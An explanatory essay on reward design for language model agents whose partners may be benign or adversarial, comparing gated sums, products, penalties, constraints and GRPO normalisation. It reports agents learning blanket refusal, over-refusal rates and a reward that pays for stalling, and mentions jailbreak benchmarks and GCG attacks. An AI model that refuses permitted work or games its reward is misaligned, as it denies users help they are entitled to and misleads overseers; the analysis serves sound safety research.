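# Reward Design for Language Model Agents Whose Partners' Intent Is Unknown

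## An agent that cannot see what its partner wants

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to hold conversations, call tools and carry out tasks for someone. Its partner is whoever or whatever it is dealing with at a given moment, usually a person but sometimes another agent or a tool whose output it reads. Most partners are benign, meaning that they have a legitimate goal. Others are adversarial, meaning that they want help with something harmful, and they have good reason to sound benign. Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical score, the reward, to guide training. Reward design is the work of deciding which behaviour should score well. It is difficult here because the right reply depends on the partner's type, benign or adversarial, which the agent cannot see.

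OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces a scheme for vetting security professionals, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may type this in order to fix the vulnerabilities. Someone who has copied another company's source code and wants to break in may type the same words, so "my" does not prove that the user owns the code. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Dual-use requests are common in cybersecurity because, as OpenAI notes in a post on cyber resilience, attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

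If the agent can only help or refuse, four things can happen.

| | Benign partner | Adversarial partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | The partner gets legitimate help | Harmful compliance |
| Agent refuses | Over-refusal | The partner gets no harmful help |

Both errors are common. Over-refusal is the less dramatic one, but OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work". *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives "How can I steal someone's heart?" as an example of a question that a safety-trained model may refuse. The paper describes the two errors as a direct trade-off, because reducing unsafe answers tends to increase refusals. A model can still be bad at both. The paper's base model gave unsafe replies 39.0% of the time on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised attacks, and over-refused 45.3%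 of the time on OR-Bench, whose prompts look toxic but are harmless. Making that model stricter or more lenient across the board would improve one figure and worsen the other, so to improve both, it has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A prompt's wording is a poor guide to what its writer wants. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opens by asking how to light the charge. They attribute the difference to the model's training, which had centred on the intent that a prompt implies.

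*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording a prompt changes whether a model answers it safely. It used 115 sets of prompts. Each set kept the underlying task fixed, varied the apparent intent from benign through dual-use to malicious, and included five wordings of the dual-use prompt. On average, the 20 models tested answered all five wordings safely in 53.24% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21.39%. In the remaining 25.37%, safety depended on the wording, which is a lot for prompts that mean the same thing. The percentages deserve some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 20 models, did the grading, and its harm scores on dual-use prompts differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human annotator differed from the others by 0.56.

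### Learning from a score

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each possible action a, such as a reply or a tool call, after a conversation s. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's weights, the numbers inside it, determine all of these probabilities, and training changes the weights.

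Reinforcement learning does this in a loop. The policy receives a prompt and samples a reply, which means drawing one at random according to its own probabilities. A scorer reads the reply and returns a single number, the reward r. An update then shifts the weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more probable and replies with below-average rewards become less so. In its simplest form the update follows the direction

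(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(a | s)

averaged over a batch of samples, where r̄ is the average reward in the batch and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that reply.

Suppose the policy samples four replies to the request about vulnerable code, two refusals that score 1 and two code reviews that score 0. The average is 0.5. Each refusal is half a point above it and each review half a point below, so the update makes the model more likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues use the same step, but they also divide by the spread of scores in the batch, cap how far one update can move the policy, and subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. Even with these refinements, the score is the only information the update uses about how good a reply is, so training does not favour a good answer over a refusal with the same score.

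Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often use other models to rate outputs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output. The judge used by Zhang and colleagues labels whether each reply is unsafe and whether it over-refuses, which means refusing a safe prompt.

A guardrail classifier, such as Llama Guard, is a model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Companies place these classifiers around finished agents to replace flagged replies with refusals, but the label can also serve as a reward in training. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) uses an LLM judge to score helpfulness and a guardrail classifier to score harmlessness.

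Training models for helpfulness and harmlessness together took shape at Anthropic with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used its score as the reward. A preference model trained on only one of the two datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* again compared models trained only for helpfulness with models trained for both.

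### A hidden type and a belief about it

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can see everything relevant to its choice. When it cannot, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world has a true state, the agent receives observations that depend on that state without revealing it, and the reward depends on both the state and the agent's action.

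Several recent papers describe conversation in this way. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before a research task. The state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed through the dialogue, and the agent observes only the exchange so far. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the intent change from turn to turn and gives the reward at the last turn. In both, the user would welcome the agent learning their intent but has not fully stated it. An adversarial partner chooses its messages to keep its intent hidden from the agent.

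*RL-ADA* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its agent handles banking enquiries from a simulated customer that learns, through its own reward, to mislead. The agent sees only the conversation, and at each turn it calls a tool, speaks or ends the call. Training uses no labels for the customer's intent, since the reward depends on the outcome. The 78 possible customer intents map onto six tools, so an unrecognised charge and a missing refund both lead to the tool for disputing a charge. The agent therefore only has to narrow the intent down far enough to pick the right action. An agent that might be facing an attacker most needs to distinguish a benign partner from an adversarial one.

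Because the agent cannot observe the type, the best it can have is a probability p that the partner is benign. This is its belief, in the technical sense of the word. Each message changes it by Bayes' rule. Let B be the probability that a benign partner would send this message at this point and A the probability that an adversarial one would. The new belief is

p′ = pB / (pB + (1 − p)A)

Suppose that 95% of partners are benign, so the odds that a partner is benign are 19 to 1. The agent then receives a message that an adversarial partner is four times as likely to send as a benign one. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1, and p, the probability that the partner is benign, falls to about 0.83. A second such message lowers p to about 0.54, so two mildly suspicious messages are enough to bring the agent to nearly even odds.

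If both types would send the same words equally often, A equals B and p does not change. This can happen with the request about vulnerable code, and reading it more carefully will not help because the text does not show which type sent it. Further conversation or outside information may distinguish the two. OpenAI's vetting scheme provides outside information. OpenAI writes that security professionals who pass it get fewer classifier-based refusals when they use GPT-5.5 for work such as malware analysis, while safeguards still block activity such as credential theft. Passing the identity check raises p before the first message arrives.

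A belief does not settle what to do. That also depends on the stakes. Say that helping a benign partner is worth b, that helping an adversarial one costs c, and that refusing is worth nothing either way. Helping is then the better choice when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently when

p > c / (b + c)

If the harm and the benefit are the same size, the agent should help whenever p is above 0.5. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, p has to exceed 0.95. An agent with a belief of 0.83 should therefore help in the first case and refuse in the second, with no change in what it knows about its partner. (Real agents have more than two options. A partial answer may keep much of b while cutting c, which lowers the bar.)

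Language models do not usually calculate this sum. What a model has learned about its partner is in its weights and internal activity, though some designs make it explicit in text. The agent in *RL-ADA* reasons in a separate text field before it acts, and Belaire and colleagues have the model write down guesses about the partner's intent and revise them during the conversation.

A model can also judge a prompt correctly and still answer it unsafely. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely, showed the model each prompt again without its earlier answer, and asked whether an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often chose a constrained answer or a refusal, even though they had already given the unsafe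 detail. Better inference about intent would help the first group, but the second needs training that makes its answers match its judgements.

### What one-sided rewards produce

Rewarding only the quality that worries the developer most, and leaving the other to the model's general judgment, does not work. To see why, assume that helping a benign partner is safe, helping an adversarial one is unsafe, and refusing is always safe. The table gives the average reward for each choice when the agent's belief is p.

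| What earns a reward of 1 | Helping | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe reply | p | 1 |
| Fulfilling any partner's request | 1 | 0 |
| Fulfilling a benign partner's request | p | 0 |

With the safety-only reward, refusing earns 1 whatever the partner's type, and helping earns less on average if there is any chance that the partner is adversarial, so the best policy is to refuse everyone. An agent that could see its partner's type would earn just as much by helping only benign partners, but it would have no incentive to do that rather than refuse everyone. A scorer that sometimes flags harmless answers strengthens the incentive to refuse, since it reduces the reward for helping but never for refusing.

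If training rewards only helpfulness, the agent's best policy is to comply with every request. The last row shows that this holds even if the developer withholds the reward for helping adversarial partners, which is possible in a simulation where the developer knows which partners are adversarial. Refusing still earns nothing, so the agent loses nothing by complying with an adversarial partner and gains by complying with a benign one. It should therefore comply at any p above zero. Belaire and colleagues likewise argue that rewarding helpfulness alone leaves the agent open to exploitation, while penalizing harm alone encourages indiscriminate refusal.

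Bai and colleagues ran into a mild form of the first failure. Early in their project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. Their explanation was that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, so a model only has to learn to spot harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be useful. The training scores fit this explanation, since the policy's harmlessness had climbed to the upper tail of the range found in the comparison data while its helpfulness still had room to improve. The reward counted both qualities, so this result shows the effect of a lopsided balance rather than of a safety-only reward, though at least one later experiment with a safety-only reward did end in near-total refusal. Bai and colleagues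 had a cleaner comparison for the opposite failure. The models they trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than the ones they trained for both.

As a partial remedy, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This raises the proportion of benign partners in training, and training fits the policy to that proportion as its starting value of p. The same reasoning suggests a risk for any reward that includes both qualities. If half the partners in training are adversarial but only one in a hundred is after release, the agent will have learned a level of suspicion that suits the training set, and it will refuse benign users too often.

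## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward

The training update needs a single number for each reply, so a developer who scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately has to combine the two scores. The formula determines how sure the agent must be that its partner is benign before helping has a higher expected reward than refusing.

Two differences settle this for any formula. Let G be the reward that the agent gains by helping a benign partner instead of refusing, and let L be the reward that it loses by helping an adversarial partner instead of refusing. By the earlier rule, with points of reward in place of real benefits and harms, helping earns more on average when

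p > L / (G + L)

The thresholds below assume perfect scorers and an agent that can only help or refuse, except where a partial answer comes in.

### The gated sum

Belaire and colleagues add the two scores:

r = R_helpful + R_harmless

R_helpful and R_harmless are each 0 or 1. R_helpful is 1 only if the partner is benign and the reply fulfils the request, so it is always 0 with an adversarial partner. R_harmless is 1 for any safe reply, regardless of the partner's intent. Reward gating means switching a term on or off based on a label that is available to the scorer but hidden from the agent.

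With a benign partner, helping earns 2 and refusing earns 1. With an adversarial partner, helping earns 0 and refusing earns 1. On average, then, helping earns 2p and refusing earns 1, and the agent should help when p is above 1/2. If the developer gives the terms weights, helping earns p(w_helpful + w_harmless) and refusing earns w_harmless, so the threshold becomes

p > w_harmless / (w_helpful + w_harmless)

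Weighting harmlessness three times as heavily as helpfulness raises the bar to 3/4.

This reward discourages blanket refusal because an agent that always refuses loses the helpfulness term on benign turns. Belaire and colleagues write that it loses the harmlessness term, but a refusal is safe, so under their own formula the agent keeps that term. The error matters for tuning the weights, because a larger w_harmless makes refusing more attractive, while their explanation suggests the opposite.

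The threshold also doesn't show how much the agent can gain by telling partners apart. An agent that could see its partner's type would earn 2 from each benign partner and 1 from each adversarial one, or 1 + p on average. If half the partners are benign, that average is 1.5, compared with 1 for helping everyone or refusing everyone. If 95% are benign, it is 1.95, compared with 1.9 for helping everyone. A training set with few adversarial partners therefore offers very little extra reward for learning to spot them. A balanced set offers much more, but it also produces the excess suspicion described earlier.

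When the reward accumulates over several turns, it can also favour delaying help. In Belaire and colleagues' simulator, a conversation continues until the agent fulfils a benign request or produces something harmful, and each turn of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Helping a benign partner immediately gives a total reward of 2. Refusing first and helping on the next turn gives 1 + 2γ, which is more whenever γ is above 1/2, because the agent receives the harmlessness reward on every safe turn. Their agents still completed at least 90% of the benign conversations on each dataset, so they did not stall indefinitely. Giving the harmlessness reward only once per conversation would remove the incentive to delay.

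### The conjunction

Zhang and colleagues give their conversation agent a reward of 1 if its reply is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. Compared with refusing, helping a benign partner gains 1 point and helping an adversarial partner loses 1, so helping again has the higher expected reward when the probability that the partner is benign is above 1/2.

This reward creates the same incentives as the gated sum with equal weights, as long as every reply is either good help or a refusal. They differ on mediocre replies. A vague answer that helps nobody is neither unsafe nor a refusal, so the conjunction gives it the full reward, while the gated sum would give it 1 out of 2. The conjunction also has no weights, so a developer who thinks harmful compliance is ten times as bad as over-refusal cannot express that in the formula.

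### The product

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give as much help as its safety policy allows, multiplies the scores. Yuan and colleagues define the reward as

r = h · s

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h counts direct help with the task, and it also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative.

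A full answer with h = 1 earns s. A safe refusal earns its own helpfulness score, h_r. The full answer is therefore better when

s > h_r

and p does not appear. Both scorers read only the prompt and the final reply, so two partners who send the same words face the same reward whatever they intend. (Intent that a user states openly does matter, since OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse someone who announces a wish to do harm.)

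Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the harmlessness score s works best when the agent has more than two options. Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question includes some borderline detail and gets h = 1 and s = 0.5. A general overview gets h = 0.7 and s = 0.95, and a refusal with suggestions gets h = 0.4 and s = 1. The overview then gets the highest reward, about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the full answer and 0.4 for the refusal.

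The incentive to refuse depends heavily on how much credit the helpfulness scorer gives refusals. If every refusal got h_r = 0, any answer with a safety score above 0, even one just short of a severe violation, would earn more than refusing. Credit for indirect help makes refusal competitive. Mild violations can still earn more reward than safe answers, since a complete answer with s = 0.6 beats a fully safe one with h = 0.5. To make the safety policy a strict limit, a developer would have to score such violations much closer to 0.

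### The penalty

The simplest way to treat the two errors unequally is to give +1 for legitimate help, 0 for refusing and −C for harmful compliance. Helping then earns p − (1 − p)C on average, and it beats refusing when

p > C / (1 + C)

The agent should help only if its belief that the partner is benign is above a threshold, which is 0.5 when C = 1 and 0.9 when C = 9. In the earlier example, this belief falls to 0.83 after the first suspicious message and 0.54 after the second. An agent trained with C = 9 should therefore stop helping after the first message, while one trained with C = 1 should still be helping after the second.

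Early in training, a large penalty can teach the model to refuse everyone. Suppose half the training partners are adversarial, the penalty C is 9, and the model cannot yet tell the partners apart. Helping then earns −4 on average, while refusing earns 0. Once all the model's sampled replies are refusals, they all get the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from comparing them.

Recent papers often use rewards with more terms, but G and L still determine the threshold. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models that handle images and text. Their reward adds 1.0 for a safe final answer and up to 0.2 for helpfulness, subtracts 0.3 for refusing a benign request, and includes a small bonus for asking fewer clarifying questions. Leaving the bonus aside, a fully helpful answer to a benign user gains 0.5 over an unhelpful refusal. Helping an adversarial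 user loses between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on whether the judge still gives points for helpfulness. The threshold for helping is therefore between 0.62 and 0.67, so an agent that is two-thirds sure its partner is benign should help, even though Cai and colleagues describe the safety term as strictly dominant.

They settled on these weights because the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance when safety and over-refusal had roughly equal weight, though they give no figures for this. If both weights were 1.0, the threshold would be between 0.40 and 0.45, so the agent should help even when it thinks its partner is slightly more likely to be adversarial than benign.

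### Switches and constraints

Two older methods avoid a fixed formula for trading off the scores. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Training used the safety score as the reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe reply or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This keeps safety training from interfering with ordinary requests, but on tagged prompts the reward again measures only safety, so the model loses no reward for refusing a tagged prompt that is harmless.

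Dai and colleagues took a different approach in *Safe RLHF* (2024). They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximised the reward subject to a limit on the cost. The standard way to do this is to work with the quantity

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

J_R is the policy's average reward, J_C is its average cost and d is the limit on that cost. The multiplier λ is the weight on harm, and it changes during training. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so harmful replies lose more reward, and drops when the cost falls below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. If only legitimate help earns reward and each case of harmful compliance has a cost of 1, λ takes the place of C and the current threshold is λ / (1 + λ). Raising λ from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

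The developer therefore chooses an acceptable rate of harm, which is easier to think about than a penalty of 9. But the limit applies to an average over the training partners, so the agent must be more cautious to meet the same d when more of them are adversarial. If the agent cannot meet the limit by telling partners apart, λ keeps rising until it meets the limit by refusing.

### What happens when the scores are added too early

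Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which applies the update described earlier to a group of replies to the same prompt. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Developers who have several rewards usually add them first and normalise the total, which loses information about the individual rewards.

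Suppose a benign partner could receive either of two replies. The first is helpful, but the guardrail classifier flags it as unsafe, so it scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. The second is a polite refusal, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Both scores add up to 1, so the update cannot reinforce one reply over the other. If the flag was a mistake, a good answer gets the same reward as an over-refusal.

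*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. Suppose a group has two replies, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Normalising the total rewards gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though a reply with a total of 2 satisfies both criteria. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, then rescales the results across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the group with totals of 0 and 2 gets advantages of about −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as when the rewards are added first. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, includes a general proof that adding first gives different mixes of rewards the same advantage. *REFLECTOR* (2026) applies GDPO to safety training against indirect jailbreaks.

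Separate normalisation does not always break the tie between the flagged answer and the refusal. If a group contains only those two kinds of reply, each reply's harmlessness score is 1 minus its helpfulness score, so the normalised scores are equal and opposite, and they cancel when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues discuss such a group, with three replies scoring (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Under their formula, each reply's two advantages sum to zero, although they write that GDPO gives the group non-zero advantages, which is true only of each reward taken alone.

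Normalising the two rewards separately does break the tie once the group includes a reply that is both helpful and safe. In a group of two refusals, one flagged helpful answer and one clean helpful answer, adding the rewards first gives totals of 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the refusals and the flagged answer remain tied. Normalising separately gives each refusal −0.42, the flagged answer −0.73 and the clean answer 1.58, which puts the refusals ahead of the flagged answer. The order reverses if the group has one refusal and two flagged answers alongside the clean one. Separate normalisation therefore punishes the rarer fault in the group more heavily, regardless of which fault is worse.

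Adding the rewards before normalising them has a more serious effect when the agent does not know its partner's type, because it can cancel the weights. All the replies in a group answer the same prompt, so they share one partner label. Under the penalty formula, replies to an adversarial partner score either −C or 0. Their standard deviation is proportional to C, so dividing by it removes C. Replies to a benign partner score 1 or 0, and normalisation puts them on the same scale. A penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9 therefore produce identical updates. For a message that either type of partner might send, the confidence threshold returns to 50%, although a penalty of 9 was meant to set it at 90%.

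Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for constrained training in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They show that adding the reward and cost before normalising replaces each multiplier λ with λ · σ_C / σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. When only the cost varies, σ_S equals λσ_C, so the effective multiplier is 1 whatever λ is. They instead normalise the reward and the cost separately and then apply the multipliers, which preserves the intended weights. Normalising over the whole batch, as Zhang and colleagues do, or leaving out the division by the standard deviation also keeps C from cancelling.

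The case for separate normalisation is stronger in theory than in safety experiments. Girgis and colleagues tested it on a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, where it stayed closer to the specified limits without reducing task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method for robots. Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, ran a more direct test on Qwen3-8B. They averaged the rate of harmful replies on three benchmarks with the rate of over-refusal on a fourth, XSTest. This average error was 19.57% for the original model, 15.52% after GRPO and 16.10% after GDPO. GDPO showed no advantage here, but a gap this small on one model does not show that it is worse.

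Part of the explanation is that no form of normalisation can find a difference where there is none. If a share q of the model's replies to a prompt are safe, a group of n replies contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.05 and n = 8, about 34% of groups contain both safe and unsafe replies. In the remaining groups every reply gets the same verdict, so a safety reward that is either 0 or 1 produces no update. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary runs, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. Their method also trains the model on safe reference answers, which provide a training signal when the group's rewards don't. Its average error was 1.88%.

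### Making one reward depend on the other

A more reliable way to break the tie is to count one reward only if the other is high enough. If helpfulness counts only for safe replies, the refusal earns 1 and the flagged answer earns 0. If harmlessness counts only for helpful replies to benign partners, the scores are reversed. The developer therefore has to decide explicitly which error is worse.

Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, their models often pursued the easy one even after the weights were changed to favour the hard one. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one fixed this. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with a second model that they trained to critique replies. Its reward for improving a reply dominated its reward for labelling the reply correctly, until they made the first conditional on the second.

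In safety training, harmlessness is usually the easy reward to earn, because a model can get it by refusing. This is a reason not to give that reward for refusing benign requests. *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives 0 for refusing a benign prompt and a bonus for an answer of above-average helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues use a milder version. For harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone. For benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. Refusing a benign prompt with scores of 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty therefore earns 0.6 instead of 0.9. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, this reward cut over-refusal on XSTest from 14.40% to 6.60%, and also penalising drift from the original model on benign prompts cut it to 1.20%. On another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO improved safety but raised over-refusal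 from 0.40% to 25.60%.

### One reward model or two

A developer can also train a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, so that the model learns to balance them. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied how this affects the reward model. They used Bai and colleagues' dataset to train 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained a third of the models only on the helpfulness data, a third only on the harmlessness data, and a third on both. They then tested whether each model gave the best of several replies the highest score.

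The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On dangerous requests that called for a refusal, the harmlessness-trained models were right 95.8% of the time and the mixed models 41.6%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other. These results contrast with their results on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous.

| Training data | Accuracy on prompts to refuse | Accuracy on prompts to answer | Mean of the two |
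|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The specialists' averages are close to the 50% that a scorer would get by always preferring refusals or always preferring answers. The mixed models were somewhat less accurate on each side but much better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, which an agent facing unknown partners needs to learn.

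Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of items at least one specialist got right that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. This is a demanding standard, because two specialists with opposite habits will get most items right between them, and some of those successes reflect a blanket preference for refusing or answering. Even when the mixed models ranked the replies correctly, their scores were closer to zero, which is more worrying for training because it leaves a weaker signal.

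To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The two specialists shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

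They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists tended to move the scores in opposite directions, with an agreement of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the agreement was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much of a conflict.

These results give some support to keeping two scorers and combining their outputs, since helpfulness and harmlessness can't compete for the same neurons in separate models. The evidence is far from conclusive because the models are small and Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any agents with them. Nobody has shown that a policy trained on two scorers would beat one trained on a mixed scorer. Each separate scorer would also have its own biases, and the formula that combines them would have to correct for a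 harmlessness scorer that almost always rates a refusal higher.

The table compares the main ways of combining the scores.

| Method | Reward | When helping beats refusing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated sum | w_helpful · R_helpful + w_harmless · R_harmless | p > w_harmless / (w_helpful + w_harmless), or 1/2 with equal weights | Equal weights tie a flagged helpful answer with a refusal; paying for every safe turn rewards stalling |
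| Conjunction | 1 if the reply is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, otherwise 0 | p > 1/2 | Useless but safe answers get full marks; the two errors always count equally |
| Product | h · s | s > h_r for a full answer, whatever p is | Mild violations can pay; the result depends on how the scorer rates refusals |
| Penalty | +1 for legitimate help, 0 for refusing, −C for harmful compliance | p > C / (1 + C) | A large C can teach blanket refusal; normalising within each prompt's group cancels C |
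| Constraint | J_R − λ(J_C − d) | p > λ / (1 + λ), with λ changing during training | If the agent cannot tell partners apart, a strict limit makes it refuse |
| Llama 2's switch | Safety score for tagged prompts or low safety scores, otherwise helpfulness score | Depends on the prompt's tag and the safety score, with no threshold in p | Refusing a harmless prompt that carries the tag costs nothing |

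## Rewarding by partner type, or by the answer alone

The gated sum gives credit for help only when the partner is benign, so computing it requires the partner's type, which is hidden from the agent. Developers can supply the type as a label during training, or they can use an output-centric reward, which scores only the content of the answer. The choice matters most for dual-use requests, where the text gives little sign of the partner's type.

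### How a gate works

Before a gated training episode begins, the developer labels a prompt, or a simulated partner, as benign or adversarial. The agent reads the message without the label and replies. The scorer then reads both the reply and the label, and the label determines which reward terms count.

The agent never sees the label for its partner's type, but it gets more reward when its replies fit that label. Suppose one user asks how to get back into their own email account and another asks how to get into an ex-partner's. Refusing lowers the reward in the first case and raises it in the second, so training strengthens whatever features the network uses to distinguish the two messages. After release there is no label or scorer, but the agent still responds to the cues that predicted the label in training.

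This works only if the label stays hidden from the agent. If the developer put the label in the agent's context, the agent would only need to read it, and would have learned nothing about partners by the time the label was removed.

What the developer labels also affects how much inference the agent has to learn. If every prompt in the training set has a single label, the agent can succeed by classifying texts into two groups. In Belaire and colleagues' setup, the type belongs to the partner. Two partners with different goals can open with the same words, so classifying texts is not enough.

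### Where the labels come from

The easiest source of partner-type labels is a dataset whose builders have already sorted its prompts. Each label then records their judgment of the text, which is not always reliable. OR-Bench, for instance, used language models to write harmful prompts, rewrite them into benign ones and filter the results. When the rewriting fails and the filter misses it, a harmful prompt is labeled harmless.

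To simulate a partner, the developer gives a second language model a legitimate or harmful goal, labels it by that goal, and lets it talk to the agent. The label is correct as long as the simulated partner pursues its goal, but it may not fit a particular turn. Under Belaire and colleagues' reward, an adversarial partner keeps its label even when it asks an innocent question, so the agent earns nothing for helpfulness by answering well.

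Real user traffic has no tags or instructions, so a developer who wants to train on it needs a classifier to guess the intent behind each prompt. Yuan and colleagues used one to sort their test prompts and found that it leaned conservative, marking some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. In an evaluation, this only changes which category a result is counted in, but if the classifier decided which reward applied during training, it would teach the agent to refuse those prompts.

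Labelling dual-use prompts is possible with enough checking. Uppaal and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write dual-use prompts for *OpenSafeIntent*, but the results were often too malicious or too benign. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify every prompt, sent the failures back for rewriting and discarded the sets that still failed. Human annotators then agreed with the dual-use label 97.8% of the time.

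An agent trained on wrong labels learns to predict those labels, including the errors. Suppose 90 of 100 similar-looking requests come from benign partners, but a classifier marks 60 of the 100 as adversarial. The agent learns to estimate a 40% chance that such a request is benign. If its reward favours helping only when that chance is above 50%, it will refuse all 100.

The direction of the error also matters. If an adversarial label leaves only a safety score, as on Llama 2's tagged prompts, labelling a benign prompt adversarial removes the agent's reason to help without teaching it that helping is bad. Labelling an adversary benign is worse if that label switches the safety score off, since a harmful answer can then earn full reward. But under the gated sum, a harmful answer to a mislabelled adversary earns 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the same total as refusing.

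### Gates in published training methods

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used their method, TARS, to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason in writing before it answers. For prompts from harmful datasets, a moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. The reward is 1 if every rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating. For prompts from harmless datasets, a general preference model scores how well the answer completes the task. In both cases, the reward is 0 if the model does not mark off its reasoning correctly.

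When Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off and the answers became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse, even when prompts were harmless or ambiguous. They then varied the harmful share of a 2,000-prompt training set from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer against attacks, but it refused more and reasoned less. Adding prompts from OR-Bench reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

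They also tested whether the gate was necessary by using the preference model to score answers to harmful prompts as well. The two approaches gave nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, possibly because a preference model trained on ordinary human judgements already scores harmful answers lower, so the single reward included some of the gate's information. Separate rewards covered a wider range of the trade-off, which let a developer choose a safer but less helpful model.

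Both the labels and the training method mattered. Kim and colleagues used the same gated reward to rank replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the safety of these models, but it had a clear effect with reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own replies during training.

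There is some evidence that TARS taught the model to recognise harmful requests. Even before the model began to reason, its internal representations separated attack prompts from harmless XSTest prompts more widely than those of models trained in other ways. But the attacks came from GCG, an automated method that adds odd-looking strings to a prompt, and those strings may explain part of the separation.

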